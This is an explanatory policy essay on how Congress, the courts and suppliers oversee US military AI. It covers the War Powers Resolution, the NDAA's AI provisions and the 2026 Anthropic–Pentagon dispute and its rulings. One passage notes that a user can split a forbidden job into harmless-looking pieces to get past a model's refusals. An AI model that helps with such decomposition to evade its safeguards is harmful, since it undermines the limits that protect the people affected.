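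A supplier sometimes knows more about a system than the army that uses it. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*), so a committee investigating Maven would want to question Palantir. On 20 November 2026 Trump made that harder by signing an executive order that requires federal contractors to notify the White House of any request from Congress about their work or communications with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A company that doesn't comply could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones, though agencies have to consider what penalty is appropriate (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*).

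The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that the order covers tens of thousands of businesses. In the same week, the White House counsel told agencies to get approval before agreeing to testify. The White House says it is protecting executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential, from legislators who harass private companies. Presidents of both parties have claimed that privilege, and courts have not treated it as absolute. A supplier's own test results might well fall outside it, but a company that depends on government contracts has little reason to challenge the order.

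Auditors can spend months on documents that legislators have no time to read, but their findings can be out of date by the time they are published. GAO finished its survey of Pentagon AI projects in August 2025 and published its audit in October 2026. A unit that replaced its model every 30 days would have done so about 13 times in between. The audit's findings about unfilled posts and a council that didn't meet stayed current longer, because offices change more slowly than software.

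### Reports to Congress drafted by AI

Congress also requires the Pentagon to submit written reports. The number required rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Rogelberg (2026) in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. Emil Michael said AI could cut the work of this reporting from 200 hours of staff time to five. Another official, Jacob Glassman, asked a short-staffed team to try the department's own tool. He said they told him about a week later that it was the best report they had written in five years. He didn't identify the report, and nobody outside the department seems to have checked the quality of either man's examples.

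If all 1,400 reports took 200 hours each and AI cut that to five, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 135 people. The saving would be worthwhile, because some of these reports probably go unread, and a short-staffed office that spends five weeks on one has less time to fix the problems it describes. Congress might also get its reports on time.

Part of a report's value comes from the work of writing it. Suppose Congress asks why the Pentagon waived the senior review in Directive 3000.09 for a weapon. An official who has to explain this in their own words may discover that the reason was poor, and perhaps withdraw the waiver. An AI model can turn the same file into a fluent explanation without anyone in the office having thought about it. The model also works from the papers it is given, so if no one recorded how often the weapon chose the wrong target, the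 draft may leave the subject out. A person who had spent 200 hours on the question might have called the unit to ask.

Congressional staff can use AI too. A model could compare this year's report with last year's and detect that a table of accidents has disappeared, which a tired staffer might miss. But AI reduces scrutiny as well as work if one model writes the report, another summarises it, and no official or legislator learns enough about its contents to be worried.

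### Libya and the 60-day limit

The US constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often fought without a declaration. After Vietnam, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution of 1973 over Richard Nixon's veto. It requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities" to report to Congress within 48 hours. If Congress hasn't authorised the operation within 60 days of that report, the president must end it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw safely.

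On 19 March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya, under a UN resolution to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's government. President Barack Obama reported to Congress two days later. Congress had not voted to authorise the operation when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 20 May, and American aircraft were still taking part. In June the administration told Congress that it didn't need authorisation, because the operation no longer amounted to hostilities.

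Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this before a Senate committee on 28 June, citing four limits. The mission was narrow and led by NATO. American forces faced little danger, with no ground troops, no casualties and no sustained exchanges of fire. The fighting was unlikely to escalate. American means were also modest. The allies flew most of the strikes, while the United States mainly supplied refuelling and intelligence, but also attacked air defences and carried out some Predator drone strikes.

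The resolution doesn't define hostilities. Koh had some precedent, because government lawyers had described them to Congress in 1975 as exchanges of fire between opposing units. But the House committee that worked on the resolution had preferred "hostilities" to "armed conflict" because it considered the word broader. *The New York Times* reported that Obama had overruled the top lawyer at the Pentagon and the acting head of the Justice Department office that normally settles such questions.

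Koh's test considers danger to Americans, so using weapons without crews makes an operation look less like war, even though the people being attacked are in just as much danger. Koh didn't claim that using drones was enough by itself, and a large bombing campaign by robots would have failed his test of limited means and probably his test of low escalation. Still, a future president's lawyers defending an uncrewed operation would already have one of the four limits met.

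Congress didn't settle the matter either. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, then 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. The Pentagon paid for the operation from existing funds, and it continued until the end of October. Members would probably have found it harder to leave the question open if Americans had been dying.

This problem predates armed drones. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days with piloted aircraft and lost nobody in combat. Congress never specifically authorised the campaign, but Bill Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had approved it by funding it.

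Speed also weakens the 60-day limit. The Institute for National Strategic Studies essay on military AI argued that a faster tempo of operations alters "how political control is exercised over force". At the rate of the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces could strike over 20,000 targets in 60 days, so a president could comply with the resolution and still finish most of a war before Congress had to vote.

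Legislators can try to use the budget instead. Democrats were trying this in early December 2026, more than nine months after the strike on the school in Minab. With government funding due to expire after 11 December, they were pressing for a ban on spending for offensive operations against Iran that would still allow self-defence, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

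### Public support when fewer soldiers die

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to bear the hardships of a war will hesitate to start one. If he was right, a technology that removes the most painful hardship should make war easier to start.

In polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars, the political scientist John Mueller found that support for the war fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. If *C* is the number of casualties, support is a constant minus 15 × log₁₀ *C*. Support therefore falls as much when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. On this formula, a technology that prevents nine casualties in ten leaves support 15 points higher, and one that halves them leaves it about 4.5 points higher. The formula can't be applied to a war with no American casualties, which drones make possible, because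 zero has no logarithm.

Polls can't isolate the effect of casualties, because support may fall for other reasons as a war continues. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued that Americans will tolerate quite heavy losses if they expect to win.

Survey experiments deal with this by randomly giving similar people different versions of the same story. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke asked Americans about hypothetical missions and varied the means of attack. People were more willing to support a mission flown by drones than one that used ground troops. Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were also more willing to use autonomous weapons when told that these would protect US forces. A drone should change opinion less when the realistic alternative is a bomber flying far above the enemy's guns than when it is an infantry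 company, because replacing the bomber removes much less danger.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino measured how people weigh their own soldiers' lives against those of foreign civilians. Their 2015 survey, published as *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), described a hypothetical war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. The United States could either continue an invasion expected to kill 20,000 of its troops or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred to use the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still did when it would kill two million.

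That survey did not involve drones, and people answering questions at home may be more careless with lives than they would be in a real crisis. But the survey still gives a reason to doubt that sympathy for the people being bombed will replace fear for one's own soldiers.

Fear of casualties can prevent justified interventions as well as bad wars. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, the United States was very reluctant to intervene in Rwanda the following spring, when extremists murdered hundreds of thousands of people. It would also be wrong to put soldiers in danger merely to keep voters attentive. A government that uses drones to protect its soldiers is doing its duty to them, but it can no longer count on the public to notice every war it fights.

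### What an election can settle

Voters need to know roughly what the armed forces are doing and which politicians are responsible for it. They know little about the military's use of AI. The Pentagon had not published the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, and by mid-September it had released no findings about Minab.

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This doesn't show what they thought about weapons, since a voter who objected to a nearby data centre would have given the same answer.

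The election will still change who can demand documents, because the majority controls the committees and their subpoenas. Incoming chairs have promised many investigations of technology companies and the administration's links to them. It is less clear which committee would investigate military AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess AI failures quickly and inform Congress about them.

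### The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026

Congress can already enforce some legal duties. Its annual defence authorisation act sets policy for the Pentagon and approves spending, though separate bills supply the money. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, has a subtitle on AI and related provisions elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

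It requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior officials will make policy on the risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The Pentagon must also develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, as LawAI, a legal research organisation, noted. Toh went through several other sections:

| Section | What it requires | What it leaves open |
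|---|---|---|
| 1061 | The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about waivers of Directive 3000.09, with the weapon, the reason and the expected duration | How many waivers it may grant, and for what |
| 1513 | The Pentagon must develop a framework to protect AI from tampering and theft | The privacy of personal data in commercial models |
| 1654 | The Pentagon may not rent missile interception as a subscription, and only federal employees or troops may decide to fire | Subscriptions to targeting software such as Maven |
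| 6602 | Intelligence agencies must track how well their AI works and whether it is safe and lawful, and must draft model contract terms | Whether agencies use those terms |
| 6603 | Intelligence agencies must have testing standards for widely available models | How strict the standards are |

Toh called the framework for intelligence agencies "threadbare" compared with the Biden White House's 2024 guidance, but welcomed the principle that Congress, not only the president, should govern this technology. Section 1061 could be the most useful in practice. A committee that learns of a waiver can ask about a specific weapon, which is much easier than asking about AI in general. But under this section, the committee won't learn about software that only recommends targets, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it.

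### The fiscal 2027 act in December 2026

The next act would go further, but it had not passed by early December 2026. The House approved its version on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft in June after a week of closed sessions, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

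In mid-October the Senate's text was still only the committee's version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Senator Tim Kaine said in November that he expected negotiators to settle the act and the defence spending bill at the same time (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). By early December they were combining the House and Senate texts and expected to release a final package within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both chambers would then have to pass it and send it to Trump. Congress has done this every year for half a century, so some act is likely, but no one outside the negotiations can be sure which AI provisions will survive.

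The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the ban would not cover choosing nuclear targets. According to Liang, the draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House bill has a similar program for AI incidents, so the idea has a good chance of becoming law. The House would pair its program with a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so neither chamber is trying to keep AI out of the armed forces.

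Congress may also find ways to hold officials accountable. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, noted that the Senate draft contains many reporting requirements and would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This penalty is minor compared with withholding money from a weapon, but that may be an advantage, because legislators who would never delay an air-defence system might be willing to restrict an under secretary's travel.

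### Germany's parliament

In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government generally needs the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends forces on an armed mission. Under a 2005 act, the government's request must state the mission, area, legal basis, duration, cost, capabilities and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it, and it can withdraw its approval later. In an emergency, the government may send forces before getting approval.

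In 2015 the court ruled on a German mission in Libya. Armed soldiers had flown in to evacuate 132 people in February 2011, and the government hadn't asked the Bundestag for approval. Nobody fired a shot. The court found that the government had been entitled to act in an emergency, but also that the need for approval doesn't depend on how intense or militarily significant a mission is. This makes an argument like Koh's much harder to make.

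The Bundestag's budget committee has to approve military contracts worth more than €25 million. Germany leased Heron TP drones in 2018 without weapons. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, who were part of the governing coalition, blocked plans to arm them, saying there had been too little public debate. The Bundestag's committees approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The check worked in that legislators could refuse, but in the meantime German soldiers abroad went without armed drones that supporters of the purchase had argued would protect them.

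These rules fit software less well. An order for tens of thousands of $300 guidance modules could stay below €25 million, and an update that gives an approved drone new abilities may need no new contract. Capping the number of soldiers does little to restrict how many targets their software can recommend. The Bundestag would have to ask about these matters itself, though it can do so before the mission begins.

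### Atomic energy and intelligence

In two American cases, a sudden disclosure started the process by which law caught up with technology. Both cases are evidence against the claim, often made by people who doubt that oversight can work, that law always lags behind.

The United States developed the atomic bomb almost entirely without legislative scrutiny. Only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the project's plants. The secretary of war asked him to drop the inquiry, and he did.

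The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 ended that secrecy. In October the War Department's allies in Congress introduced a bill that would have let military officers run atomic energy. The House committee at first held one day of hearings. Scientists who had built the bomb came to Washington to lobby against the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed civilian control in December. President Truman signed a version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. A civilian commission took over the laboratories and factories on 1 January 1947, and it had to keep a new joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed".

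The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put civilians in charge of the bomb, which was easier because the government already owned the plants, no other country had the bomb, and making one required scarce material and enormous factories. Software for picking targets, by contrast, belongs partly to companies, and rivals have their own. The act also kept most atomic information secret, so civilian control didn't let the public see much more.

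The second disclosure came on 22 December 1974, when Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The Senate set up an investigation five weeks later under Frank Church. His committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and published its final report in April 1976. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee that May, 17 months after Hersh's article. In October 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required a special court's approval for much of the government's spying inside the United States. A 1980 law gave the intelligence committees the same right to be kept "fully and currently informed".

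Congress passed the surveillance act less than four years after the article appeared, but long after the abuses began. Telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since 1945, and Congress did not learn of the practice for 30 years. In both cases, legislators moved fairly quickly once they knew, so most of the delay came from secrecy.

Military AI falls between these cases. The public knows that the Pentagon uses AI and roughly how much it wants to spend on it, but not how often the AI is wrong. The intelligence reforms may be the better model for overseeing it, because they gave a permanent committee access to secrets instead of setting rules for one machine. But the reforms didn't prevent the next secret program. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush ordered surveillance without the special court's approval. His officials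 told only a few members of Congress, and the public learned of the surveillance from *The New York Times* four years later.

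## Suppliers' conditions and the courts

The surveillance that Bush ordered in 2001 depended on telephone companies, because they held the records. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that one of them, Qwest, had refused to hand over its customers' call records without a court's approval, while larger companies cooperated. Qwest's refusal protected only its own customers. In 2008 Congress gave the companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

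Suppliers of military AI can also refuse, and they may learn how officials want to use a system before any legislator does. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on two limits on the Pentagon's use of its model Claude, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal and military business. Two federal courts have since ruled on that response, with opposite results.

### How a supplier can limit its customer

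A supplier can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain tasks, or decline to sell.

A contractual limit works only if the supplier can find out that the customer has broken it. When an ordinary business uses Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The Pentagon used a separate version called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see what military users typed or read the risk score that a safeguard gave each prompt. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from the Pentagon or a leak.

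A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them wherever it is deployed, including on a classified network. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

But a model has little information beyond what its user tells it. A request to match phone locations to names looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters, and a user can split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces. The supplier also can't tighten a model's restrictions after delivery. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down, and can only offer a new model, which the department tests and may reject.

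A company's refusal to sell is a weak check when other companies can supply the same technology. If any of four companies could supply it, the purchase fails only if all four refuse, which happens about 6% of the time if each refuses independently with a probability of 50%. By contrast, an order that needs 50 soldiers can fail because one refuses. A company's refusal also doesn't affect copies the customer already has.

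It can still cause delay. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* (2026) cited *The Washington Post*'s finding that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems, and that the Pentagon kept using it in the bombing of Iran after announcing that it would stop. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers has more power to cut off access, at least until agencies carry out Trump's June memorandum against such cut-offs.

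### From Google's pledge to "any lawful use"

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles promising not to build weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity.

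Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. OpenAI had dropped a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024. By December 2025, Google's Gemini had become the first commercial model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The executives may well have been right about democracies, but a company's limits are an unreliable check on military use if it can drop them without anyone else's approval.

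Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI services. Under the clause, a use still has to be lawful, but it no longer has to be permitted by the supplier's policy as well. This leaves the department's own lawyers as the first people to decide whether a use is allowed, and often the only ones.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

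American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy barred lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

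In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that a better model could remove. It also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", and a better model would make that problem worse.

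The Pentagon's most serious complaint was about who would be in charge during an operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. No commander would want to call a supplier during an attack. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond those two limits. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the department imposed any sanctions, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it that the company did not object to that use.

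On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February, Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

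Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote that day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides were arguing mainly about who could stop the Pentagon from changing its plans.

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments like the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He ordered the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The ban would have stopped a company that made army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

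Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth used two laws. According to Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the challenge to the designation under the supply-chain security act of 2018, but that court generally couldn't hear the company's other claims. Those went to Lin's court in California.

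| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Main law at issue | A defence procurement law from 2010, and the constitution | The supply-chain security act of 2018, and the constitution |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

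Lin's injunction in March restored the situation as of the morning of 27 February. It didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. Lin wrote that if officials had real security concerns, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude."

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness". But the judges hadn't yet decided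 whether the designation was lawful, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and exceeded its authority under the 2010 law. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that she permanently blocked that designation. Anthropic welcomed the decision and said it remained focused on working with the government, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

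Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act. Parnell wrote that the ruling "completely validates the Department's position", while Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

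In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed Claude from Maven. The Pentagon could probably have done this even if Anthropic had won both cases, because Lin had always accepted that the department could choose its suppliers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would likely take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

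### Why the judges disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering secret acts like planting malicious code, which are quite different from a company openly refusing a contract term.

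The 2018 act uses "otherwise manipulate" where the older law uses "otherwise subvert". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work that the contract allowed. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Both courts could be right about what the statutes mean.

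The courts' views on the technology were also closer than the results suggest. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation Lin reviewed, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government no longer defended that claim when the case came to judgment. Its remaining worry was that a future model could contain hidden changes. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This opacity is a problem for testers, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

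The courts' rulings on retaliation are harder to reconcile. The government argued that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Dorf on Law also questioned whether the company was being punished for speech. The refusal is difficult to separate from the speech because Anthropic said the same things in public as in the negotiations. Lin's best evidence of retaliation was Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit still rejected the retaliation claim.

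The courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's mistake about how Claude works if it had been given notice. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought a hearing wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind. That may well be true, but it is an odd reason to deny a hearing, because it would excuse any secretary who had already made up his mind from listening to the other side.

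The September ruling could affect many AI suppliers besides Anthropic. The majority relied on the fact that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude", but most large commercial models also refuse some requests. If such restrictions are enough for a designation, a secretary could exclude almost any AI supplier with safeguards in its model. Anthropic argues that the ruling extends a law about hostile foreigners to "presumptively" cover every government contractor. The government would still have to show that a designation was necessary for national security, but the ruling suggests that judges will seldom second-guess it. Training a model to refuse is the only limit that still works after delivery, and it now carries a legal risk for the supplier.

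### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use "for all lawful purposes" but said it still prohibited use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens.

The published parts of OpenAI's contract bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This adds little, because Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons once senior officials approve them. OpenAI said the agreement tied the department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so relaxing the directive later wouldn't relax the contract. Outsiders can't confirm this without the full text.

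The first version of the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In early March the company announced stronger wording, which bars intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use the models.

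As written, this is quite close to one of the limits for which the government had just punished Anthropic. But it is narrower, because "intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave out Americans whose data officials collect while looking for someone else.

OpenAI also relied on technical limits. It would run its models only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment at the front. It would control its own safety software and keep engineers with security clearances involved. This should let it see more than Anthropic could, although how much it sees on classified networks isn't public. In an internal memo reported by the press, Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, but his criticism is fair where software can't determine the purpose of a request. If OpenAI could use its control of the cloud to stop a forbidden use, it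 would have the kind of power that Trump's June memorandum was meant to remove.

### What "lawful" leaves open

"Mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition, and much of what people fear from it may be legal. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past locations from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling doesn't apply when an agency buys location data from a broker, as any company can. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it didn't think it needed a warrant for such purchases. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to require court approval when agencies buy such data, but the Senate never passed the bill.

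For years the main limit on this practice was the time analysts needed to read the data. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to combine one person's purchased locations, browsing records and contacts into a profile. Profiling a million people would take four million hours, or 2,000 analysts working for a year. If a model could do each profile for 10 cents, the job would cost $100,000. An agency could do it without buying any new kind of data or breaking any additional rules.

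The profiles would also contain mistakes. If the model wrongly linked 1% of those people to an extremist group, 10,000 people could come under suspicion, and most would never learn why.

Defenders of the clause can fairly point out that officials have to respect the constitution, and that the department's intelligence agencies have rules on collecting and keeping information about Americans. Analysing purchased data can also help to find foreign spies. But the executive wrote many of those rules and can change them. Congress has never decided whether a cheap profile of everyone should be legal, and the clause treats the lack of a decision as permission.

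The gap is smaller for autonomous weapons. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. But they don't set an acceptable error rate, so a buyer can't tell from the word "lawful" whether Claude is reliable enough to fly a drone.

### What courts can check

Judges are most useful when the government has done something specific to someone who can sue. They can check whether its action complied with a statute, whether it followed the required steps, and whether its reasons match its evidence. Lin did all three. The 2010 law required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters to six committees didn't discuss any. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for banning its contractors from all business with Anthropic.

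National security weakens this review but doesn't end it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to keep up arms production. Lin quoted a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She also asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the Constitution. He was reluctant to answer yes or no, but Lin thought the answer was obviously yes.

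Courts rarely review how the armed forces use a weapon. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that President Clinton said was linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied any such link and sued. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because whether the attack was justified was a political question for the elected branches. If the military destroyed a building that Maven had mislabelled, a court would probably dismiss the owner's suit for the same reason.

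Secrecy also makes surveillance hard to challenge. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a surveillance suit by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't prove that the government was intercepting their calls with foreign contacts. Someone profiled from purchased data would have the same difficulty. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue because Trump and Hegseth had announced its punishment publicly.

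A supplier can win in court too late to avoid harm. Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, exactly six months after Trump ordered a six-month phase-out. Her earlier injunction had limited the damage, but before it took effect, contractors had begun looking for ways to stop using Claude, and more than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic about the ban. The company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood. A smaller supplier might have accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of waiting for a ruling.

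### Who should decide

The strongest case for leaving the decision to an elected government concerns suppliers in general, not only Anthropic and its two limits. A modern force buys software from dozens of companies, and if each could set its own rules, a commander would have to satisfy all of them at once. A future chief executive with different politics might refuse to help defend an ally, and voters could not remove them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" when a vital supplier "reserves control" over lawful uses. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

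This is a very good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a poor one for stopping other companies from buying Claude for unrelated work. The argument also assumes that voters, legislators and judges can see what the government does with the software, which they often can't.

One argument for letting companies refuse is that they know how their products fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from understanding how Claude fails, and weren't meant to second-guess military expertise. An engineer who thinks a bridge can't carry a tank should be free to say so and refuse to certify it. If the government punishes such refusals, the next engineer may keep quiet. In Lin's court, 38 people working in AI argued that the sanctions would chill professional debate. Former security officials also supported the company. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l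 Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reported that a group including Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case.

A supplier's expertise is a better argument for conditions on weapons than for conditions on surveillance. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how often Claude makes mistakes, but it has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up for security. On surveillance, it can claim only the freedom any seller has to turn down work it thinks is wrong.

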